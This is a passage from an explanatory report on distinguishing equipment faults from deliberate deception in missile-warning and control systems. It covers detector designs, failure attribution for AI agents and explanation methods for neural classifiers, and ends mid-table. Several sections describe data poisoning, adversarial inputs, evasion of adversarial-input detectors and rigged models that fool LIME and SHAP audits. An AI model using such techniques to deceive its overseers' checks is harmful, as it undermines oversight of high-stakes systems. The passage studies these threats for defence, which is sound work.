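Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, add a second detector at the machine's end of the link. It has a copy of the controller's program and gets the sensor's reading before it goes over the network, so it can predict which command the station should send. If a forger changed 52 to 55 on the network, the station would send a command suited to 55 degrees, and the second detector would find that it did not fit 52. If the heater or thermometer was at fault, both ends would have the reading 55, the command would fit it, and only the station's detector would sound.

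| Station's detector | Machine's detector | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No fault or attack |
| Alarm | Quiet | Fault |
| Quiet | Alarm | Attack |
| Alarm | Alarm | Fault and attack |

The table assumes an attacker careful enough to avoid triggering the station's detector. A clumsier forgery, like the one in the tank, would trigger both detectors, and the table would wrongly add a fault to the diagnosis.

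Xue and colleagues tested the design on a simulated drone. When an attacker altered the commands and adjusted the readings to match, only the machine's detector sounded. A fault set off only the station's detector, and that attack and a fault together set off both. But when a fault coincided with a replay of old readings, only the machine's detector sounded, because the replay hid both the fault and the attack from the station. Operators would have correctly diagnosed an attack but missed the fault.

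The design also depends on strong assumptions. The machine and controller must be close to linear, and the detectors need accurate models of both. The operators' instructions to the controller must be zero or follow a fixed pattern, because they are not otherwise available at the machine's end. Under these assumptions, Xue and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot evade both detectors just by adding false values to the commands and readings. They report their tests as graphs of individual simulated runs and give no rates of missed attacks or false alarms.

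Li and colleagues propose three arrangements. In the first, the fault detector and the attack detector both sit at the machine's end. In the second, only the attack detector sits there, and it sends its findings over a well-encrypted channel to the station, which looks for faults. In the third, the station has to detect attacks itself, so the machine's end adds a private correction to each command and never transmits that correction. Someone watching the network would then struggle to work out what a convincing forgery should look like. Designers choose a false-alarm rate in advance and calculate the threshold from it, but real equipment would achieve that rate only if its noise matched the model.

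With the private correction, the station stops checking for attacks once the machine's end reports a fault. Li and colleagues call detection at that point "unrealistic and, from the engineering viewpoint, also unnecessary". That may be acceptable in a factory, which can stop a faulty machine and investigate. A warning system has to keep monitoring, because a real nuclear attack could come while officers are dealing with a fault.

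### Finding where a number changed

Another approach compares records of the same reading at several points along its path. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, do this for software that manages small power sources such as solar panels and batteries. They use the measurement in the field, the network packet that carried it, and the log of the program that received it. They check each value against a histogram of past normal values, then trace which later calculations in the program depend on it.

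Ahsan and colleagues worked through five cases. If the field measurement, the packet and the program all contain the same abnormal value, the likely cause is a fault. If the packet differs from the field measurement, someone may have falsified it in transit. If the value changes inside the program in a way its inputs don't explain, that suggests an attacker has corrupted the program's memory.

| Case | True cause | What the records showed | Diagnosis |
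|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equipment fault | The same abnormal reading in all three | Fault |
| 2 | Falsified packet | Packet and program log differed from the field measurement | Falsified data |
| 3 | Corrupted memory | Normal readings, then an unexpected value for reactive power | Corrupted memory |
| 4 | Corrupted memory | Somewhat unusual readings in all three, then an unexpected value for active power | Corrupted memory |
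| 5 | Equipment fault, with a packet altered to mislead the analyst | Packet and program log differed from the field measurement | Falsified data (wrong) |

In the fifth case, the equipment really had failed, and the field instrument recorded a value of about 1.97 million. An attacker changed the value in the packet to about 1.90 million. Because the records no longer matched, the analyst blamed falsified data for the failure. The tampering had not caused the failure, and the analyst might have left the real fault unrepaired. A small change to genuine missile-warning data could similarly lead officers to detect the tampering and wrongly conclude that there were no missiles.

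Ahsan and colleagues invented the events in all five cases, modelling them on real ones, and report no accuracy figures. An analyst still has to choose which part of the program to examine and decide what the evidence means. The method also needs a history of normal operation and reasonably complete logs that an attacker could not have rewritten. It is therefore better suited to finding the cause of an incident afterwards than to making a decision within minutes.

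### Tests on reactor data

Wang, Di Maio and Zio, in *A Non-Parametric Cumulative Sum Approach for Online Diagnostics of Cyber Attacks*, use the timing of alarms. They simulated a 300-megawatt reactor cooled by molten lead, in which one temperature sensor feeds two channels. One channel controls the reactor and the other only monitors it. For each channel, the software keeps a running total of deviations from normal. In simplified form:

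new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + latest deviation − allowance)

The allowance keeps ordinary noise from building up, but a small, persistent error eventually pushes the total over a threshold. If the sensor breaks, both channels receive the same bad readings and cross the threshold at about the same time. If an attacker falsifies only the control channel, the monitoring channel still has true readings and crosses the threshold later or never. When it does cross, this is presumably because the controller has acted on the false readings and changed the real temperature.

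In 100 simulated runs with normal operation, the total never rose above 3.6, so Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 4. They then simulated 100 runs with known causes. The two alarms were 0 to 3 seconds apart after sensor failures and 12 to 501 seconds apart after attacks, and the researchers set the dividing line at 10 seconds. In one comparison, a sensor failure that added a false offset of about 7.6 degrees set off both alarms at once, while an attacker's imitation of that failure set them off 66 seconds apart. The gap exists only because the simulated attacker altered one channel, and an attack that altered both in the same way would look like a sensor failure.

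Dahm and colleagues trained a neural network on data from the normal operation of a real reactor, Purdue University's PUR-1. The network predicts the reactor's behaviour from eight signals, and unusually large prediction errors are treated as possible anomalies. A further stage estimates how much each signal contributed to an anomaly. Rules about how the signals relate to one another then help separate replayed data from other anomalies. The system detected falsified data with more than 93 per cent accuracy and less than 1 per cent false positives. Unlike the designs with a detector at each end, it does not need the reactor to be linear or in a steady state.

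Dahm and colleagues usually count detection as successful if it comes before the false data differ enough from the truth to do harm. That is sensible for a reactor whose temperature is drifting. They make an exception for false emergency shutdowns, where the difference is large at once, and a warning display that jumps from zero missiles to 200 is much closer to that case. A forger might also design adversarial inputs to mislead the network itself.

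### How much of this would work for missile warning?

Comparing direct sensor feeds with processed ones resembles the design with a detector at each end. The computers between a warning sensor and a display have known inputs and follow fixed rules, so a second copy of the program could predict what the display should show. Officers made a rough version of this comparison by eye in November 1979 and June 1980. Software could do it continuously and probably within seconds. The comparison would not have helped with the Mt. Hebo alarm or with Petrov's. In both cases the sensor itself had apparently registered something misleading, so the direct and processed data would have agreed.

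The engineers' labels transfer less well to warning data. In most of these studies, faults occur in the machine or its sensors, while attacks occur on the network or in the computers. In June 1980, a chip failed in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. False missiles appeared at the Strategic Air Command about 12 minutes before they appeared at the Pentagon, and they never appeared on NORAD's own warning display. Wang and colleagues' 10-second rule would wrongly classify this as an attack. Ahsan and colleagues' method would find a mismatch between the source and the message, and would wrongly treat it as a sign of falsified data. These methods can locate where the data changed, but they can identify a deceiver only if faults and attacks happen in different places.

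The readings of warning sensors are also harder to predict than those of a reactor. A reactor model can use the commands the controller has sent, but nobody tells warning officers when another country will launch a missile, and sunlight and weather keep changing the background. If a warning model predicts no launches, a real attack and a convincing forgery both produce large residuals. A neural network trained only on normal operation would flag both, and there are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack from which it could learn the difference.

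Once a missile seems to be in flight, officers can use its satellite track to predict when and where a radar should detect it, because its motion obeys known laws. A reflection from a cloud would fail this test, as would a forged satellite track with no matching radar track. But officers would have to wait several minutes for the radar, and a deceiver who understood the physics and could reach both sensors could still pass the test. Announced test launches give officers a nearly known input for checking that the whole chain works, but they don't show how the chain would respond to someone trying to mislead it.

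If deception is rare, even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one anomaly in 1,000 is deliberate, and that a detector catches 93 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Of every 12 anomalies it labelled deliberate, about 11 would be accidents. The rate of one in 1,000 is illustrative. There is no documented case of spoofed nuclear warning, so nobody outside government has the data to measure the real rate.

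## Do learned systems make errors harder to trace to a cause?

Engineers eventually traced NORAD's false missile counts of June 1980 to a failed chip. A learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, can report missiles that don't exist even when no part of it has failed. Investigators would then have to work out why its training led to that answer, and several explanations might fit. How much this matters for nuclear warning depends on where armed forces use learned systems, and they have disclosed little about that.

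### How much machine learning is there in the warning chain?

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command "will use" artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning (ML) to speed up human decisions (quoted in Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*). He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that much of the adoption still lay ahead.

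According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the United States is already applying AI in "some components" of its nuclear command systems. Those systems cover early warning, decision-making and the deployment of forces, so the phrase doesn't establish that a learned model helps anyone judge a warning. The Air Force and Space Force officials in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* describe what they hope AI will do, such as speed up decisions, deliver orders more reliably, and help with intelligence and maintenance. They want humans to approve each step, or at least to supervise and be able to intervene.

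The most specific public plan dates from September 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software would combine radar, satellite images, video and classified intelligence into "confidence-scored alerts". It would have to display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two. Analysts could review the alerts, or the software could pass them straight to automated systems. This was a request for proposals about space and missile threats in general, so it isn't evidence of what nuclear warning officers use now. The Space Force is also about to field a new missile-warning architecture, according to Albon, but it isn't publicly clear how much it will rely on learned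 models to process its data.

No public document seems to identify a learned model now in service that judges whether a nuclear attack is under way. This is only weak evidence that no such model exists, because a secret one would also be missing from public documents.

The limits that governments have announced mostly concern launches. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) recounts that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. That agreement would not restrict a model that labels bright spots in satellite images, because the model does not authorise anything. The American defence act for 2025 says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, but its examples are how weapons function, how orders are checked and the need for human action in carrying them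 out. Cotton promised more broadly that a human would stay in the loop for all actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them, which ought to include warning.

### One false launch, five possible causes

Suppose engineers train a neural network on archived infrared images, each labeled "launch" or "no launch". Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's scores, which run from 0 to 1, match the labels well. One night five bright spots appear over a missile field, and the network scores each at 0.97. The spots are sunlight reflecting off high clouds, also the likely cause of the Soviet alarm of September 1983. The operators check the equipment and find no fault.

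The error could have come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. The archive may contain few clouds lit from this angle. A new satellite could also cause a shift, even in familiar weather, if its images differ from those in the archive.

The network may also have learned a spurious feature, a detail that happened to go with the right answer during training but has nothing to do with missiles. If most of the archived launches took place at dawn, the network may have learned to treat dawn light as a sign of a launch. Random sensor noise might have pushed a borderline cloud over the threshold. Somebody may have corrupted the training data, by accident or on purpose, so that some sunlit clouds were labeled "launch". Or the image may be an adversarial input, designed to make the network give a wrong output.

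| Cause | What investigators should find | Observation that would help to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | The scene is unlike the training images in lighting, season or satellite | Other harmless scenes with the same unfamiliar conditions also get high scores |
| Spurious feature | The score depends on a detail unrelated to a rocket plume, even in familiar conditions | Editing out that detail lowers the score, although the bright spot is still there |
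| Sensor noise | The extra brightness comes and goes at random | The same satellite's next scan of the same cloud gets a low score |
| Corrupted training data | The archive contains sunlit clouds with the label "launch" | A copy of the network trained without those images gives the cloud a low score |
| Adversarial input | The score depends on a faint, finely tuned pattern in the image | The pattern is missing from an untouched copy of the image, or slight blurring removes the error |

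More than one row of the table can apply to the same error. A network that relies on dawn light may work well for years and fail only when a new satellite begins to see dawn from another angle. That failure involves both a spurious feature and a distribution shift. Corrupted labels can also create a spurious feature. None of these causes is a hardware fault like a failed chip. Sensor noise does come from the hardware, but it is normal in a working sensor.

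Few of these observations would be available within minutes, because most require the original image, the training archive and the exact version of the network, and retraining takes time. The officers on watch can still check a second satellite and the radars, whichever row of the table is right.

Distribution shift and adversarial inputs are especially hard to tell apart. A common safeguard measures how far an input lies from the training data and flags anything unusual. An unfamiliar cloud and a tampered image can both trigger the flag, so it doesn't show whether anyone intended the error. A careful attacker may also avoid the flag. In 2017 the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten proposed detectors of adversarial inputs and found ways to evade all of them.

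There seem to be no public experiments of this kind on missile-warning data. In related work on nuclear power, Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022) report in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* that university teams working with a US national laboratory subverted several learned models, including some of the kind that classify a reactor's condition. The results are good evidence that such attacks are possible, but they don't establish that an investigator could later tell an attack from an ordinary error.

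### What a combined score leaves out

A network's score depends on how common launches were in its training images, so a score of 0.97 usually doesn't mean a 97 per cent chance of a launch. Suppose that half of the training images showed launches and that the scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.97 then means that a launch is about 32 times as likely as something harmless to produce such an image (0.97 divided by 0.03). If the odds of a launch were one in a million beforehand, they are now about 1 in 31,000. An officer who took the score at face value would overestimate the chance of a launch by a factor of about 30,000, even though the score was accurate for the mixture of images used in training.

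Combining sensors into one score can hide a disagreement between them. Take two cases, using likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly evidence favours an attack:

| Case | Infrared | Radar | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors disagree | 10,000 | 1/20 | 500 |
| Sensors weakly agree | 25 | 20 | 500 |

If all these figures are right, the two cases justify the same belief about an attack. But suppose the infrared reading came from a sunlit cloud and is no evidence either way. The radar evidence alone then cuts the odds of attack by a factor of 20 in the first case and raises them by a factor of 20 in the second. An officer who could see the separate figures would know to question the infrared reading in the first case, but one who saw only the number 500 would not. An investigator who had only that number afterwards could not tell which sensor had gone wrong.

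Designers can avoid this by displaying and storing each sensor's result next to the combined one. Doing so is harder if a single network takes in the raw data from both sensors, because there may be no separate infrared and radar results to display. Engineers could rerun the network with one sensor's data blanked out, but it may not have been trained on blank inputs, so its output might mean little.

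Adding models helps only if they fail on different occasions. Suppose three networks each mistake 1 per cent of sunlit clouds for launches. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same cloud one time in a million. If a tenth of each network's errors come from the same gap in shared training data, all three will be wrong about one time in a thousand. This is a common-cause failure, like the faults in NORAD's shared computers. It could be harder to spot than those faults, since the networks might come from different companies and run on separate machines.

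### Experiments with AI agents

Most experiments on tracing AI errors use agents, which are programs built on large language models that work through a task in steps. They often work in teams and exchange messages. An investigator usually has a readable log of what the agents wrote, and nobody has tried to conceal the error, so tracing it ought to be easier than explaining a neural network's output for an image.

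In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 such systems. Three experts identified the agent responsible for each failure and the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The work took them about 84 hours, and each was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of the labels.

Language models then tried to identify the same agents and steps. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time. The best method for finding the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 11.6 per cent for random guessing. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell almost to zero.

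The methods did better at identifying which agent caused the most failures overall. This is useful to a company with thousands of failed runs, but an investigator of nuclear false alarms may have only one incident to study.

Results have improved since then. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each log into a diagram of which agent had used whose work, then follow an error back to its origin. On teams of agents that software had assembled, this raised the share of errors traced to the correct step from 46 to 55 per cent. The 46 per cent came from the same newer model reading only the raw log, so much of the progress since 2025 probably comes from better models.

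But those logs have at most ten steps. On a more complex, hand-built system with much longer logs, the method found the right step only 29 per cent of the time. The method in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) had reached 18 per cent on that system. The paper's qualitative analysis found that simpler methods often picked the agent where the error became visible, not the one that had introduced it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) likewise warns that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

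*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much complete logs help in tracing failures. It used 220 failures with complete logs, which included the instructions and messages each agent had received as well as what it wrote. A model found the right step in 17 per cent of cases without the inputs and background information, 30 per cent with them, and 33 per cent when it could also rerun the system to test possible causes. Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 failures from 2025 and judged that nobody could reliably find the cause of at least 21 per cent from the agents' outputs alone.

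| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each task | 54% | 14% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete logs | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete logs and reruns | 67% | 33% |
| Bakish and colleagues, short logs | 71% | 55% |
| Bakish and colleagues, hand-built system | 64% | 29% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the failures and the models differ. Chen and colleagues also gave their model the correct answer to the original task, which makes an error easier to spot.

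### When a high score means little

Some systems score far higher because of a flaw in the data. A later collection, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders made each one by inserting a controlled error into a successful run, so they know where the error is. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one part of the collection the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, an accidental result of how the builders inserted it. Models trained on these examples found the faulty step 99.7 to 100 per cent of the time. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Models without this training had scored 56 to 59 per cent, and those also tested with the added reasoning lost at most 9 points.

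The trained models had learned a spurious feature, which is one of the faults that such tools would have to find in a missile classifier. There are few real false alarms to learn from, so developers would have to train diagnostic software for warning systems largely on simulated faults and might run into the same problem. Xu and Gao also tested a simple classifier on another collection, using only the words in each step. It located 66 per cent of the deliberately inserted errors but only 20 per cent of the natural ones.

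Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that on their data a rule that always picks the last step as the cause is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. They then replayed 596 failures and found an action that had made success impossible in only 66 of them. In the others the agent had stopped with the task unfinished, and the step labelled "decisive" had been chosen by convention.

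Even experts may disagree about where a failure began. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. The paper argues that language models have seemed worse at this task than they are because earlier tests accepted only one answer. When asked several times, a model gave different explanations that matched different experts.

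An error in a warning system can also have several plausible explanations. An investigator could reasonably blame the false raid of November 1979 on the misplaced test data, on the testing with live computers or on the refusal to pay for a separate machine. The investigator would still need to check whether a proposed cause made any difference, because the plausible explanations could all be wrong.

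These experiments are only indirect evidence about missile warning. A classifier that examines one image doesn't take dozens of steps or exchange messages with other systems, so there is less to search through for the cause of an error. But its intermediate results are numbers that people can't read the way they read a log. Chen and colleagues' finding that missing inputs make causes much harder to find is the most likely to apply to missile warning.

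### Older warning systems were hard to diagnose too

Engineers could not always trace false alarms to a cause before learned systems, and a fair comparison has to account for that. The Mt. Hebo radar and the Oko satellites both relied on handwritten software, yet the cause of the radar's false alarm is still uncertain, and the explanation of the Oko false alarm that Petrov handled is partly a guess.

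Learned systems have an advantage here because engineers can copy software and run it again. With a saved image and a copy of the network, investigators could repeat the error thousands of times and change one thing at a time. They could do this on a separate computer, without the risk of setting off another alert, as NORAD did in June 1980. *CARE* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind for customer-service agents. The procedure reruns a failure while varying the model, its instructions and its tools independently, and keeps the label "unknown" if it cannot isolate the cause.

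But a rerun does not always reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored a simulated task from snapshots that appeared identical to the original. In one setting 9 of 24 continuations differed from the original run, and in another 20 of 24 did. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have trusted them. The snapshots had left out the program's position in a sequence of random numbers, and restoring it made all 24 match. An image classifier with no random element should be easier to rerun accurately.

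Learned software might also expose faults that people miss. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares an agent's internal activity with its activity during successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. That would suit missile warning, where failures are rare and attacks are unknown. Given one failed and one successful run, the detector would rank the failed one as more suspicious about 79 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. A similar comparison based on the text of the runs would do so 55 per cent of the time. For failures with no visible error, the detector's figure was only 62 per cent. Because most of its alarms would be false when failures are rare, Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to choose which runs people should review first.

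Learned systems probably make an error easier to reproduce but harder to explain. If someone had saved the image and the right version of the network, investigators could confirm within hours that the network gives a particular cloud a score of 0.97. With a handwritten program, they could then look for the rule that caused the error and correct it, but a network has no such rule to read because its answer depends on millions of weights at once.

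Corrections to learned systems are also harder to check. According to Hayes, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction relies on review boards to strictly control changes to the warning architecture and its procedures. A board can check a change to a rule by reading it, but retraining a network to ignore one kind of cloud may also alter its response to other scenes, including real launches, and the board could discover this only by testing.

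### Will officers question the machine?

An officer who accepts a model's answer without question won't look for the evidence that would reveal an error. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were students, and trained officers might be more careful.

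Crew training can make over-reliance on software worse, though. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. That software followed written rules, so over-reliance is not limited to machine learning.

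Soviet evidence is mixed on whether officers trust automated warnings. Petrov thought his colleagues would have accepted the computer's warning, but all but one of the missile divisions that received a false alert order in the mid-1970s ignored it. This may be because they had learned to expect different things from their equipment. A very reliable learned system would give officers little practice in doubting it.

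Officers also need something to check the machine's output against. In November 1979 they rejected a convincing display of a raid because they could look at the sensor data directly. An officer who receives only a combined score, five seconds after the data arrive, is formally part of the decision but has no independent reason to disagree. Investigators would also lose evidence, because much of what is known about the June 1980 alarms comes from officers who compared their displays with the sensors and with one another. An officer who had only repeated the model's answer could tell them nothing beyond the model's output.

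## What would an explanation of a model's output have to show?

An officer who receives only a combined score has no independent reason to doubt it. An explanation could give the officer a reason, but only if it contains something the officer can check or act on in the time available. An investigator who studies the same score weeks later can use a much longer explanation and needs different information from it.

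### What an officer could use within seconds

In the earlier example, a neural network mistook five sunlit clouds over a missile field for launches. Suppose the network now combines images from two infrared satellites into one launch score of 0.97. The first satellite has registered five bright spots. The second is working and has a clear view of the same field from another direction, but has registered nothing. The spots appeared less than a minute ago, so no radar could have confirmed a launch yet.

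The officer has to decide how far to believe the score and what to check first. Four facts would help.

| What the explanation should show | In this warning | What the officer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which sensors drove the score | Almost all of it came from the first satellite | Ask the ground station about that satellite |
| Which sensors disagreed | The second satellite is working and has detected no plume | Treat this as a warning from one sensor |
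| How far the input lies from the training data | Very few training images had the sun so close to the line of sight | Give the score less weight |
| What change would reverse the result | The score would collapse if the spots stayed still over the next few scans | Watch those scans |

The second row has to show that the satellite is working, because a failed satellite would also detect nothing. There seems to be no public standard for explanations in nuclear warning, so this list comes from what officers checked in past alarms.

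An investigator would ask why the network gave sunlit clouds a high score, which training images led it to do so, and whether a proposed repair would make it miss real launches. Answering these questions may take thousands of reruns and some retraining, which is reasonable for an investigation lasting weeks but too slow to help the officer on watch.

Even a short explanation takes time to read. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long people spent reconsidering a decision after seeing an AI suggestion. Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long when the important features were highlighted, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with a written description. An officer who would otherwise spend ten seconds on the score might spend forty on a paragraph about it. People took about half as long when the AI's suggestion matched their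 first choice, so they probably scrutinize a mistake least when the model makes it too.

Layout can reduce the delay. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small screens, structured explanations added less than half as much time as unstructured ones. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) proposes explanations of two or three seconds under time pressure and longer ones when the pressure drops, which seems about right for the four facts above.

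Designers could also leave out the verdict. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, contrasts systems that recommend an action with systems that only gather and organise information. A warning display of the second kind would show the two satellites' results side by side and let the officer judge.

### Four methods on the same warning

*Feature attribution* divides a model's score among its inputs. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, takes its formula from game theory and averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the network's score is 0.01 with neither satellite's data, 0.99 with the first satellite's alone, 0.00 with the second's alone and 0.97 with both. Then:

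first satellite = ½ × [(0.99 − 0.01) + (0.97 − 0.00)] = 0.975

second satellite = ½ × [(0.00 − 0.01) + (0.97 − 0.99)] = −0.015

The two figures add up to 0.96, the difference between the score with both satellites and the score with neither. SHAP's formula guarantees this, so it is not evidence that the explanation is good. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with this property trivially pass a test for it.

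SHAP correctly identifies the first satellite as the source of the score, but it is bad at showing that the second satellite disagrees. The second satellite's figure is close to zero because the network gave its clear view almost no weight, and a dead satellite could get much the same figure. The officer needs to know that a working sensor contradicts the score, regardless of how much weight the network gave that sensor.

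LIME, another common attribution method, makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. *XposedMIA* (2026) explains that LIME and some versions of SHAP need only the model's outputs, so they work on a model whose internals are unavailable.

A *saliency map* does something similar for a single image by shading each pixel according to how much it affected the score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. If the map shaded the dawn horizon and not the five spots, the officer would have good reason to distrust the score. But if it shaded the spots, the officer would learn very little, because the map could look the same whether the spots were clouds or missiles.

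A *counterfactual explanation* is an altered version of the input, as close as possible to the original, that reverses the model's answer. It directly meets the fourth requirement. But the smallest such alteration may consist of scattered, tiny pixel changes that no cloud or missile could produce, so designers would have to restrict the search to physically possible changes. An officer who read "The score would be 0.2 with the sun five degrees further from the line of sight" would know to suspect glare.

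*Similar-example retrieval* finds the training images closest to the new one and shows them with their labels. Some image is always the closest, however strange the new scene, so the display also has to show the distance. Retrieval software often measures similarity using the network's own internal features, and a network that mistakes sunlit clouds for plumes probably represents the two similarly. The software might then retrieve five genuine launches to match a cloud, making the mistake look correct. Matching scenes by sun angle, season and satellite would avoid this.

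| Method | Which sensors drove the score? | Which disagreed? | How unfamiliar is the input? | What would reverse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Yes | Only if the network gave the disagreement weight | No | No |
| Saliency map | Only areas within an image | No | No | No |
| Counterfactual | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Yes, if limited to realistic changes |
| Similar examples | No | No | Yes, if it gives a sound distance | No |

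The two middle columns are mostly empty. Displaying each sensor's own result and separately measuring how unusual the scene is would probably do more to fill them than a better explanation method would.

### Does the explanation match the model?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves on a particular input. An explanation can look sensible without being faithful, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by deliberately breaking image classifiers. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the saliency map after each step. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it memorised meaningless labels. A map that depends on what the model has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

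Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the model's layers had random weights. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers had random weights, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. Maps from two other methods kept the object's outline but scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

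That last effect was strongest in images with a blank background, such as handwritten digits. An infrared image of five bright spots on a dark earth is similar. Some methods would probably outline the spots neatly even for an untrained network, so an officer can't judge a map by whether it looks right.

Numerical tests are better than looking, but they can contradict one another. Two common ones are:

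sufficiency = full score − score using only the inputs named in the explanation (lower is better)

comprehensiveness = full score − score after removing those inputs (higher is better)

Suppose the network uses the spots' brightness, movement and location, and one explanation names brightness while another names location. With invented scores:

| Explanation | Score with only this input | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
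|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Location | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Brightness is the more faithful explanation by the first test, and location by the second. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests and a third standard one can reverse each other's rankings. They argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of test. The removal test seems to suit an officer better, because an officer needs to know whether the warning would still stand if one sensor turned out to be wrong. The imagined warning would not, since its score without the first satellite is 0.00.

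*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if the model has been trained for the kind of change used to test the explanation, such as a missing input. Engineers could train a missile-warning network with one sensor at a time blanked out, which would also prepare the network for losing a satellite.

Recent results for SHAP are not very encouraging. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's figures for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. The figures had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effects (1 would be perfect) and close to zero with their direction. An officer would need the direction to tell whether a sensor's data supports or contradicts a launch. But these were internal features of a language model. With two or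 three sensors, engineers can run every combination and check SHAP's figures directly.

### Can someone forge an explanation?

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated between people but looked fair under both methods. LIME and SHAP work by feeding a model altered inputs, which often look unlike real data. The rigged software detected these inputs and used a harmless model for them, but used the discriminating model for real cases. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the deception reduced accuracy very little. Later work proved that such deception can remain possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations made afterwards and does not inspect the model.

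This trick requires control of the software, so the threat to a warning system would come from a dishonest supplier or an intruder. Armed forces that hold the model can at least inspect it.

An attack on the image needs less access. Pesce and Wei (2025), in *eXIAA*, altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, yet the explanations changed greatly while the predicted class stayed the same. They needed only the model's predictions and explanations. During a real attack, a deceiver with similar access might leave the launch score at 0.97 but move the shading from the missile plumes to a nearby cloud bank. The network would then appear to have reacted to a cloud, and the officer might reasonably dismiss the warning. However, Pesce and Wei used ordinary photographs and standard networks, and outsiders would have far fewer chances to study the explanations of a secret military system.

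### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

A faithful, untampered explanation still has to help its reader. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. People's accuracy alone is a poor measure of this, because those who follow a good model more often will be right more often even if they get no better at spotting its errors.

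In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to the officer's second requirement. They asked 240 people whether the prices in used-car advertisements were reasonable. A language model gave a combined verdict, and some participants also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the car's specifications. The researchers chose the advertisements so that the combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time, both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they disagreed.

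| | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
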